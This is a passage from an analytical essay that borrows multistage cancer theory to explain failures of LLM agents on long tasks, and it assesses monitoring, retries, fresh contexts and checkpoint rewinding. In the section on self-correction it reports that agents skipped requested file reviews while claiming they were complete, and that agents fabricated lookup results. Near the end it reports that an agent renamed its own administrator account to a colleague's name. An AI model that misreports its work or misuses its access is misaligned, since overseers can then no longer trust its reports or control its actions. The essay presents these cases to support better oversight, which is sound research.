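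*Sporadic, late-onset, and multistage diseases* (2022) is more cautious. About two-thirds of the diseases it covers have incidence curves consistent with several stages, but two models with different biological meanings both fit well, so it considers it unlikely that all of these diseases have a multistage cause. It also finds that bladder cancer appears to take fewer steps in smokers. Smoking may speed up one step so much that it no longer limits the rate. Similarly, if a change of prompt made one kind of error very common, an agent might seem to need fewer errors to fail, even if the same combination of errors still caused its failures.

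### Inherited and sporadic retinoblastoma

The most convincing count of the mutations needed to cause a cancer came from comparing two groups of patients. Retinoblastoma is a childhood eye cancer that sometimes runs in families. Knudson (1971), in *Mutation and cancer*, studied 48 cases and published reports, and proposed that the cancer requires two mutations. Children with the inherited form are born with one of these mutations in every cell, so only one more is required. In other children, both must occur in the same cell after conception.

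The timing of the disease depends on one slow step in children who inherit a mutation and on two in the rest, so the two groups should get it at different ages. Knudson's cases supported this prediction.

The number of tumours gave a separate check. Knudson estimated that the second mutation produces three tumours on average in a child who inherits the first. If tumours arise independently, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and e^(−3), or 5%, of carriers should have none. If each tumour is equally likely to be in either eye, 35% of carriers should have tumours in only one eye and 60% in both. About 63% of carriers who get the disease should therefore have it in both eyes. Little gives the actual share as over 60%.

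Researchers found the gene, RB1, 15 years later. A tumor can start when a cell loses both copies of it, so the two mutations in Knudson's hypothesis turned out to be real.

Armitage and Doll's rule would have failed here. The retina finishes most of its cell division by the age of five, so retinoblastoma becomes rarer after early childhood, and the rule gives a count below one when the hazard falls. Comparing the two groups still works because both have the same kind of retina, growing on the same schedule, so anything that distorts the curve affects both groups.

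For cancers that follow the power law, the comparison takes a simple form. If people in one group are born with the first of n changes, dividing the hazard of everyone else by theirs leaves

λₙ(t) / λₙ₋₁(t) = u₁t / (n − 1)

The ratio grows in proportion to age, so the two log-log slopes differ by exactly one. *Age-specific incidence of inherited versus sporadic cancers* (Frank, 2005) extended Knudson's comparison to colon cancer and found that the multistage theory explains the difference between inherited and sporadic cases. The comparison shows that the inherited mutation replaces one step, but it doesn't show how many steps there are in total. For retinoblastoma, the total came from the further finding that only one step remained.

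Not every comparison gives the expected difference. *Numbers of mutations to different types of colorectal cancer* compares hereditary and sporadic tumours with the same defect in DNA repair. The hereditary patients start with one mutation in a repair gene, so their tumours should need one fewer new mutation, but the estimated difference was more than one.

### Patients whose cells mutate faster

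Tomasetti, Marchionni and colleagues (2015), in *Only three driver gene mutations are required*, compared patients with different mutation rates. If a cancer needs n mutations and each becomes m times as frequent, the early hazard rises by a factor of mⁿ. Comparing the rise in mutations with the rise in cancer then gives n without the age curve.

Such a comparison is very sensitive when the power is high. *A simple algebraic cancer equation* predicts that a 10% higher mutation rate would raise the risk of bowel cancer about 1.8-fold, which is close to 1.1 to the sixth power.

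Some colon cancer patients have cells that can't repair a common type of DNA copying error. According to Lian and Durrett, these patients have 7.7 to 8.8 times as many mutations as others, and a colon cancer rate 114 times as high. The simple rule gives

n = log(114) / log(7.7) ≈ 2.3

or 2.2 with the higher mutation figure. Tomasetti and colleagues conclude that colon cancer takes three mutations, and they reach the same number for the commonest type of lung cancer. They argue that four would have produced a larger increase in risk.

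The simple rule can't establish by itself that n is three. It gives only a lower limit on n, because a mutation that happens before the repair system fails, or that doesn't depend on repair, adds to n without adding to the exponent. The patients may also differ in more than their mutation rates. *Hyper-mutational processes provide a head-start for weak cancer drivers* (2026) notes that many colorectal tumours with this repair defect seem to develop from a different kind of polyp, through different mutations. The comparison would then be between two routes to cancer, and the exponent would not describe either one.

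Still, the result is a useful warning, because for the same disease, the slope of the age curve suggests about twice as many mutations as the comparison does.

### Two proposed tests for agents

Both comparisons have counterparts for agents, which are much easier to experiment on than patients. The tests below are proposals based on the cancer work, and their predictions are new calculations.

Researchers could test whether one error is enough to cause failure by starting runs with an error already present, much as a child can be born with an inherited mutation. They would take an error that the agent made in a failed run and put it into the files and history of a new run on the same task. Control runs would start from the correct version of the same step. If one error is enough, the runs with the planted error should fail unless the agent repairs the damage. If failure takes more than one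 error, many of them should succeed.

A passing run shows that an error isn't fatal only if the error is still there at the end, so checking for this is essential. If the agent removed the error, the run shows only that the agent can recover.

Replaying failed runs leaves unclear whether one error was enough to cause the failure or two were needed. Planting two errors, A and B, separately and together would resolve this. If the run fails with only one of them planted, that error is fatal on its own, and if it fails only when both are present, it takes both. This test doesn't require a hazard curve. Who&When Pro, the collection of inserted errors described earlier, could support part of the test if it also included the insertions that agents survived.

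**Changing the error rate.** Researchers could also double the error rate and see whether early failures double, quadruple or rise eightfold, as predicted earlier for agents that fail after one, two or three errors. They could do this by replacing a known share of the agent's correct actions with faulty ones from its own failed runs.

The table gives predictions for both tests, assuming agents have a 50% horizon of one hour and never correct their errors. In the last column, failure takes three errors, but the first error makes the other two ten times as frequent.

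| | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 3 | n = 3, dependent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success at 15 minutes | 84% | 93% | 97% | 93% |
| Success at 15 minutes with one planted error | 0% | 66% | 86% | 34% |
| Rise in failures at 15 minutes when the error rate doubles | 1.8-fold | 3.1-fold | 5.0-fold | 3.4-fold |
| Rise in failures at one hour when the error rate doubles | 1.5-fold | 1.7-fold | 1.8-fold | 1.6-fold |

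The error-rate test works only on tasks well short of the horizon. At one hour, half the runs already fail, so the failure rate can at most double. Researchers should also compare results task by task, because an agent that always fails a task will fail it at any error rate, and averaging over such tasks makes the rise in failures look smaller.

Unlike the slope, this test still works when the agent corrects its errors. In the example with two simultaneous errors, doubling the error rate would raise the flat hazard from 0.17 to 0.58 per hour, about 3.5-fold. If a single error were fatal, the hazard would at most double.

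Dependent errors are a bigger problem because they can make the inferred number too low. If the first error makes the others more frequent, an agent that needs three errors to fail can pass 93% of 15-minute tasks and have 3.4 times as many failures when its error rate doubles, very close to the prediction for two independent errors. If the later errors followed immediately, failures would only double, and the agent would seem to need one error. The planted-error test also underestimates the number, because the planted error makes the others more frequent too.

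However, the two tests are off by different amounts, so running both can reveal the dependence between errors. An agent that needs two independent errors to fail should pass 66% of 15-minute tasks after one is planted, while the agent in the last column would pass 34%. Comparing the number of new errors after the planted one with the number in the control runs would show the dependence directly.

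The error-rate test has the same weakness as the comparison of colon cancer patients, because an intervention that makes only some of the required errors more frequent gives only a lower limit on n. Corrupted actions might also make an agent more careful, or lead it to make more mistakes of its own, so researchers would have to measure how much the total error rate changed. If the rate rose by half instead of doubling, failures that require two errors would become at most 2.25 times as frequent. Someone who assumed the rate had doubled would then infer that failure requires barely more than one error.

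## What each reading implies for monitoring and error correction

Engineers who run agents have to decide when to check a run, whether to restart it and how often to try again. The best choice often depends on whether failures come from one fatal error, from several errors, or from a hazard that falls as the run goes on. Calculations below without a cited source are new and, unless noted otherwise, use the earlier model, in which errors arrive at a constant rate and all tasks of the same length are equally hard.

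### Catching errors before or after they take effect

If one error is fatal, there is no warning in the run before it happens. A monitor that notices the error afterwards can stop the run and save money, but it can't rescue the run unless someone can undo the damage. To prevent the error, a monitor has to check each action before it takes effect. If failure takes two or more errors, a monitor can also find and fix a latent error while the run can still succeed.

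The same monitor prevents a larger share of failures when failure takes more errors. If failure takes n errors and errors are rare, failures are proportional to the error rate raised to the power n, so catching half of all errors cuts failures to a half, a quarter or an eighth for n = 1, 2 or 3. The table shows the effect on an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour.

| | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
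| Failures in the rare-error range | cut to 1/2 | cut to 1/4 | cut to 1/8 |
| Failures on 15-minute tasks | 16% → 8% | 6.7% → 1.9% | 3.0% → 0.5% |
| Failures on one-hour tasks | 50% → 29% | 50% → 21% | 50% → 15% |

The 50% horizon doubles in all three cases because success depends only on the error rate multiplied by task length. These figures assume the monitor catches every kind of error equally well.

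A monitor that raises an alarm at the first error gives early warning, but it also flags runs that would have succeeded. When failure takes two errors, 34% of runs on 15-minute tasks contain at least one error, but 80% of those runs pass anyway. When it takes three, 49% contain an error and 94% of those pass. An engineer who stopped every run at the first alarm would therefore stop far more runs that would have passed than runs that would have failed. Even repairing the errors could cause more failures than it prevents. With two required errors, a repair that saves half of the flagged runs that would have failed must cause fewer than about 12% of the other flagged runs to fail, or it won't reduce failures overall.

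*Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) describes the same trade-off in practice. It tested language models that watch an agent and interrupt when they expect it to fail. Even perfect predictions would have raised success by at most 4 to 8 percentage points, because correcting an agent mid-run can itself cause problems. When interruptions disrupt more runs than they rescue, the paper recommends letting the runs finish and choosing among the results.

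The readings also differ on when failures happen. On tasks at the 50% horizon, 32% of failures occur in the first quarter of the run if one error is fatal, compared with 13% if it takes two and 6% if it takes three. If the hazard truly falls within tasks, with a shape of 0.6, the share is 52%, which would justify watching the start most closely. Early checks are still useful if failure takes several errors, because the errors arrive evenly throughout the run and a monitor can look for latent ones from the start.

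A check before an action can catch an error only if there is evidence that the action is wrong. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, 32 of the 95 failed runs already contained something that contradicted the error when the agent made it. A check limited to the run so far could have caught the error in at most those 32 runs, though one that also queried files or databases might have caught more.

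### Predicting failure early in a run

Many published monitors try to predict whether a run will fail, without looking for particular errors. Researchers usually score them by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. Several recent monitors score between 0.85 and 0.94.

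Much of this success may come from recognising hard tasks. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that solved one software task in nine of ten runs and another in only one of ten. A predictor that gives every run of the first task a risk of 0.1, and every run of the second a risk of 0.9, has an AUROC of 0.90 without looking at any run. But it can't tell which runs of the same task will fail, so its AUROC within each task is 0.5.

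In the paper's large collections of runs, more than 99.9% of the pairs behind the usual score were runs of different tasks or by different models. For pairs with the same task and model, early predictions scored about 0.50 to 0.55, close to chance. This was true of the paper's own predictors, other researchers' monitors, and tools that read the model's internal activity.

For weaker models, prediction improved as the run went on. For three Llama-3 models, the within-task AUROC rose from 0.52 after two turns to 0.65 after twenty. For the stronger Qwen3-Coder-480B, it stayed at chance. Across 17 models on another benchmark, the AUROC was 0.83 for the weakest model and below 0.5 for the two strongest.

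These results might seem to show that failures have no early cause, but even an ideal monitor would do badly early on. Suppose a monitor sees every error as soon as it happens and ranks runs by how many they contain. If the task is at the agent's 50% horizon, its AUROC would be:

| Share of the task completed | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 3 | Falling hazard (shape 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
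| 25% | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| 50% | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.87 |

Early in a run, most of the errors that will cause failure haven't happened yet. Prediction scores are a poor way to tell whether failure takes one, two or three errors, because the scores are so close in all three cases. Weak early prediction fits a falling hazard least well, since a falling hazard puts many failures near the start. But this is only slight evidence against a falling hazard, because real monitors miss errors.

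Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also estimated how good a monitor must be for stopping unpromising runs to be worthwhile. They replayed recorded runs under a fixed token budget, assuming that the agent could use the saved tokens on other tasks. Stopping runs after five turns helped only when the within-task AUROC reached 0.84 to 0.93, depending on the budget. On another collection of runs, even perfect prediction didn't help at the smaller budgets. An ideal monitor in the table would reach 0.84 by the halfway point only if the hazard fell, so stopping runs early based on a prediction is unpromising under nearly every reading.

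### Clearing latent errors at intervals

Engineers can also pause the agent at regular intervals and remove any errors they find before it continues. The benefit depends strongly on n. Suppose errors arrive at rate u, each check removes every latent error, and checks are τ hours apart in a run of T hours.

1. Every interval starts without errors, so the run fails only if n errors arrive within the same interval.
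2. When errors are rare, the probability of n errors in one interval is about (uτ)ⁿ / n!.
3. The run has T/τ intervals, each with the same chance of failure.

Multiplying the last two gives

probability of failure ≈ T × uⁿ × τⁿ⁻¹ / n!

If it takes n errors to make a run fail, the number of failures is proportional to the interval between checks raised to the power n − 1. Checking twice as often therefore halves failures when n = 2 and cuts them to a quarter when n = 3. When n = 1, checking more often doesn't reduce failures, because the first error ends the run before the next check.

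The table gives exact probabilities of failure for a ten-hour run with an average of 0.2 errors per hour.

| Checks | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 59% | 32% |
| Every hour | 86% | 16% | 1.1% |
| Every half-hour | 86% | 9% | 0.3% |

Imperfect checks still help. If each hourly check finds a latent error only half the time, failures with n = 2 fall from 59% to 30%. Engineers could also use the interval to learn about n. If checks remove errors reliably and checking more often doesn't reduce failures, a single error is probably enough. (A check that finds nothing would give the same result, so they would have to plant a few known errors to make sure that it works.)

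Leaving monitoring and error correction to the agent would be risky. In the runs Li and Cai studied, Qwen3-8B corrected all of its errors in only 14% of those that contained any. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study in which coding agents skipped files they had been asked to review in 68% of runs. In 80% of those runs, they either reported a complete review or didn't mention the gap. It also cites tests in which agents reported an explicit tool error 91% of the time but a plausible wrong value only 59% of the time. Latent errors are more likely to resemble the plausible wrong value than the explicit tool error.

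The same study assessed which controls could have reached the original error in each of its 95 failed runs. A control counts as reaching an error if it would have seen the error and could have acted on it. The last column shows the number of runs in which the control was the most direct remedy.

| Control | Runs it would have reached | Most direct remedy |
|---|---|---|
| An independent judge that reads the evidence | 70 | 11 |
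| A fixed statement of the task and its limits | 64 | 17 |
| Checking beliefs against the environment | 41 | 17 |
| A rule for stopping stalled runs | 38 | 14 |
| Recording a source for every stored fact | 36 | 20 |
| Human review | 31 | 0 |
| Tests | 20 | 8 |
| Saving and restoring the agent's state | 1 | 0 |

Recording sources was so often the most direct remedy because about a quarter of the errors were fabrications, such as results from lookups the agent never made. A rule against storing unsourced claims would have blocked most of these fabrications. Most of the runs were question-answering tasks, so tests might rank higher for coding agents. The numbers also come from judgements of transcripts, and nobody has rerun the agents with the controls in place.

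Someone or something flagged a deviation in 29 of the 95 runs, and agents responded to trouble in 34, usually by retrying or making a new plan, but none of these responses removed the error completely. Typically, the agent changed its next action but kept the false belief that had caused the problem. In the formula, a check like this doesn't start a new interval, because the latent error remains when the agent continues.

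### Fresh contexts and fresh agents

Another option is to hand the unfinished work to a fresh agent, or to the same model with an empty context and a summary. Whether this helps depends on how the hazard changes during the task. Suppose an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour is given a two-hour task, and after the first hour a fresh agent takes over with the hazard of an agent that has just started.

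| Hazard within the task | One agent throughout | Fresh agent after one hour |
|---|---|---|
| Rising (shape 1.5) | 14% | 25% |
| Constant | 25% | 25% |
| Falling (shape 0.6) | 35% | 25% |

If the hazard rises, handing the task to a fresh agent helps, as long as the fresh agent doesn't inherit the cause of the rise. It probably won't if the original agent was struggling with a long context, but it probably will if that agent had put errors into the files it hands over. If the hazard truly falls, the handover does harm, because the fresh agent lacks whatever made the original more reliable, such as its knowledge of the codebase.

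The success curve alone can't tell us which row applies. Some readers of Hamilton's analysis have concluded that splitting a long task among fresh agents must be a mistake, because κ is below 1 and each new agent starts again at the high initial hazard. For example, with κ = 0.7 and a 50% horizon of ten hours, one agent completes 16% of 40-hour tasks and 69% of four-hour tasks. Ten agents working four hours each would therefore all succeed only 0.69¹⁰, or 2.6%, of the time.

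This calculation multiplies average success rates, which treats the ten parts as if they came from unrelated tasks. But if the falling curve comes only from differences between tasks, parts of the same task tend to be similarly hard. Suppose each task has its own constant hazard λ. A fresh agent passes a four-hour part with probability e^(−4λ), so ten fresh agents, one per part, complete the task with probability e^(−40λ), the same as a single agent. Averaged over all tasks, both approaches succeed 16% of the time.

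Zhao's frailty model extends the result to other within-task shapes k. If a task is split into m equal parts and a fresh agent does each one, together they succeed as often as a single agent would on a task m^((1−k)/k) times as long. All three rows below have the same success curve, with κ = 0.7.

| Within-task shape (k) | One agent | Ten fresh agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 16% | 2.6% |
| 1 | 16% | 16% |
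| 1.5 | 16% | 34% |

The argument against splitting is therefore correct only in the top row, where all tasks of the same length are equally hard and the hazard falls within each task. METR's repeated runs point towards a constant or rising hazard, which makes splitting neutral or helpful. But these figures assume that handovers add no work and lose no information, and that someone can divide the task correctly in advance. Any of these assumptions could easily fail on a 40-hour software project.

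Experiments on puzzles also support fresh contexts. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) gave several models the optimal strategy for two puzzles and asked them to carry it out. The models generally did better when they made each move in a separate call, with only the current position in the prompt, than when they wrote out the whole solution at once. The exception was GPT-5.2, which did better on larger puzzles when each call continued for as many moves as it could before the next call started, because some moves that it got wrong at the start of a call were easier after a few correct ones.

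### Retrying failed runs

Retries help most when failures are due to bad luck. If an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding on every task and its runs are independent, at least one of two attempts succeeds 75% of the time, and at least one of eight 99.6% of the time. However, runs of the same task tend to have the same outcome, so an agent is more likely to fail a task it has already failed once than an average task.

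For tasks with an average success rate of 50%, the chance that at least one of two attempts succeeds is 100% minus the chance that both do. The earlier predictions for a β of 0.8 were that both attempts succeed 36% of the time if the hazard within each task is constant, and 43% if it rises with k = 2. At least one attempt would then succeed 64% or 57% of the time, compared with 75% if all the tasks were equally hard. For a given success curve, greater agreement between runs is evidence of a rising hazard, but it also means that retrying a failed task is less likely to succeed.

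GPT-5's results near its horizon show how limited the gains from retrying can be. The tasks split about evenly into those it always passed, those it always failed and those it sometimes passed. If it had a 50% chance on each attempt at the mixed tasks and no chance on the ones it always failed, it would solve 58% of all the tasks within two attempts, 65% within four, and no more than 67% with any number of attempts.

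Repeated runs of newer models often agree too. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested two OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini, on 82 engineering tasks, with each model attempting each task three times under each of four strategies. All three runs had the same result in 75% of cases. GPT-5.4 passed 62% of the tasks with the basic strategy. If it had had a 62% chance of passing every task, all three runs would have agreed only 29% of the time.

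It therefore makes sense to choose which tasks get more attempts. When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed recorded runs of 500 software tasks on a budget of two million tokens, taking the tasks in turn solved 53. A method that favoured tasks that used few tokens and tasks that another model had often solved, and updated its choices after each result, solved 162. A method given the true success rates in advance would have solved 173. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of the method that solved 162, because it was given each task's average token use from the start.

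Retrying also requires a reliable way to recognise success and can do damage outside the run. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a test in which an agent performed an action but never received the confirmation. Retrying repeated the action's external effects in 53% of trials. If the action were a payment, repeating it could be worse than the original failure.

### Returning to a checkpoint

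An agent can return to a point before the mistake instead of continuing from a damaged state or starting again. Zhuang and colleagues built AgentRewind, a system that saves the agent's context and workspace files each time the model makes a decision. When the agent judges that it is stuck, it chooses an earlier checkpoint and writes a note about what it has learned. The system then restores the files and context from that checkpoint and adds the note.

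Each of the 82 engineering tasks had five to twelve requirements, which a program checked in order. After every submission, the agent learned the first requirement it had failed. A run ended in failure if the agent failed the same requirement on five submissions in a row.

GPT-5.4 completed 62% of the tasks when it could only continue and 88% when it could rewind. Rewinding had a larger advantage over the best alternative on tasks that normally took longer runs. On another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.0, rewinding raised the success rate from 79% to 83%. Starting from scratch with notes from earlier attempts gave only 71% there, perhaps because it discards correct work along with the mistake.

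A paired comparison gives more direct evidence of recovery. Zhuang and colleagues took 50 failed runs and made two copies of each final state, one where the agent could rewind and one where it could only continue. Both copies received a message pointing out the repeated failure and asking for a different approach. The agent completed the task in 30% of the copies with rewinding and 8% of those without it.

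One AgentRewind example shows how a checkpoint can make a fatal error reversible. The agent had to repair a software library and leave six deliberately malformed files unchanged, but it ran a program in the wrong mode and overwrote them with valid ones. An agent that could only continue made new malformed files, but their contents didn't match the originals, so it failed. An agent that restarted got the originals back but lost its repairs, and it still hadn't met every requirement after 26 restarts. With AgentRewind, the agent returned to the moment before it ran the program, kept the repairs and passed.

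Zhuang and colleagues also removed parts of the system one at a time.

| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Full system | 88% |
| Files not restored | 44% |
| No note from the earlier attempt | 51% |
| Context not restored | 66% |
| No rewinding at all | 62% |

Restoring the context without the files was worse than not rewinding at all, probably because the agent then forgets changes that are still in its workspace. A fresh context can therefore do harm even if a long context contributed to the failure. The note matters too, since an agent that forgets why it failed may follow the same plan again. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* similarly found that restoring the agent's own state from a plain checkpoint would have been enough in only 35 of its 95 failed runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or a stopping rule, so the agent would have repeated it.

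These results don't show how many errors a failure takes, because rewinding can undo a single fatal error and can also remove latent errors when failure takes several. In both cases, the agent must learn that something is wrong, which it did through automatic checks in these experiments. AgentRewind can't undo anything outside the workspace, such as a network request.

### Voting on every step

A more radical approach is to correct errors at every step. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle of moving a stack of disks between three pegs. With 20 disks, the puzzle takes 1,048,575 moves, and a single wrong move counts as failure. A model with a 1% error rate per move would typically fail within the first hundred or so moves.

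The system asked GPT-4.1 mini, a relatively small model, for one move per call, with the strategy and the current position in the prompt. For each move, it collected answers until one was three votes ahead of any other. It discarded answers that were badly formatted or unusually long, because these were more often wrong. The system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

If each answer is correct with probability p and all the wrong answers agree with one another, which is the worst case, the probability that voting chooses the correct move is

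p^d / (p^d + (1 − p)^d)

where d is the lead required. The chance of completing s moves is this probability raised to the power s. With a 1% error rate, a lead of three would complete the million-move puzzle 34% of the time and a lead of four 99% of the time. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so very long tasks need only slightly more votes per move.

In the puzzle, one wrong move is fatal. With voting, a wrong move requires several wrong answers to the same question. The system starts a new vote for each move, so wrong answers can't accumulate from one move to the next. Engineers can therefore raise the number of errors needed to cause a failure, even when the task naturally has n = 1.

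The calculation relies on errors being independent. In preliminary tests, Meyerson and colleagues asked for each of 10,000 randomly chosen moves twice, and no move was wrong both times. In the full run, most moves needed only a few votes, but one took 18 rounds.

Pushkin and Abbé found that the same kind of voting works much less well on Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two rows of pieces swap places. With 12 pieces on each side, the puzzle takes only 168 moves, but voting led OpenAI's o4-mini to a complete solution in just 16% of runs. A few positions caused most of the errors, and at some of them the model was wrong more than half the time. In such cases, more votes make the result worse. If the correct answer has a 40% chance and a single wrong answer has the other 60%, voting until one answer leads by three gives the correct answer 23% of the time, and voting until one leads by ten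 gives it less than 2% of the time.

LEAD, the proposed alternative, gives the model more context when its answers disagree. The model predicts eight moves ahead from both the current and the previous position, and the system uses those predictions to vote on the current move. This raised o4-mini's success rate with 12 pieces from 16% to 56%. With 13 pieces, it succeeded in 76% of runs, while voting on isolated moves never succeeded. Different models also struggled at different positions, so combining several models might help too.

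Both experiments used puzzles with a known strategy and clear individual moves. In software work, an agent has to find the steps itself, and two correct answers may look different, so voting is most promising for parts of a task that have short, comparable answers, such as reading a value from a file.

### Choices that hold under every reading

Some measures make sense without knowing n. The simplest is making errors less frequent, because halving the error rate doubles the 50% horizon whether failure takes one error or several. Extra checks on irreversible actions are also worthwhile whatever n is, because finding an error later won't undo the action. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* recommends matching monitoring to the stakes of an action, how easily someone can reverse it, and how much freedom the agent has. It lists payments, deleted data and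 sent messages as irreversible.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. Logged in as an administrator, the agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. A rule for stopping stalled runs would have ended the wait, but protecting the account would have required a check before the renaming.

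For reversible work, saving the files and the context together makes it possible to undo a fatal error or remove latent ones. Tests and judges should look at the files or databases themselves, because the agent's own account may contain the same mistake. The price is that these checks sometimes interrupt good runs. In Zhuang and colleagues' experiments, a safety model that reviewed every action made GPT-5.4 perform markedly worse than simply continuing. (It was looking for unsafe actions, not for mistakes in the work.)

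The readings disagree most clearly about fresh contexts, but engineers can test their effect directly. They could randomly choose half of their runs to continue in a fresh context at a fixed point, with the same files, and compare the two groups' final success rates. If the true rates were 14% and 25%, as in the example of a rising hazard, the difference would be about two standard errors with 100 independent runs in each group. The result would show whether fresh contexts help on those tasks, even if nobody knew how many errors it takes to cause a failure.
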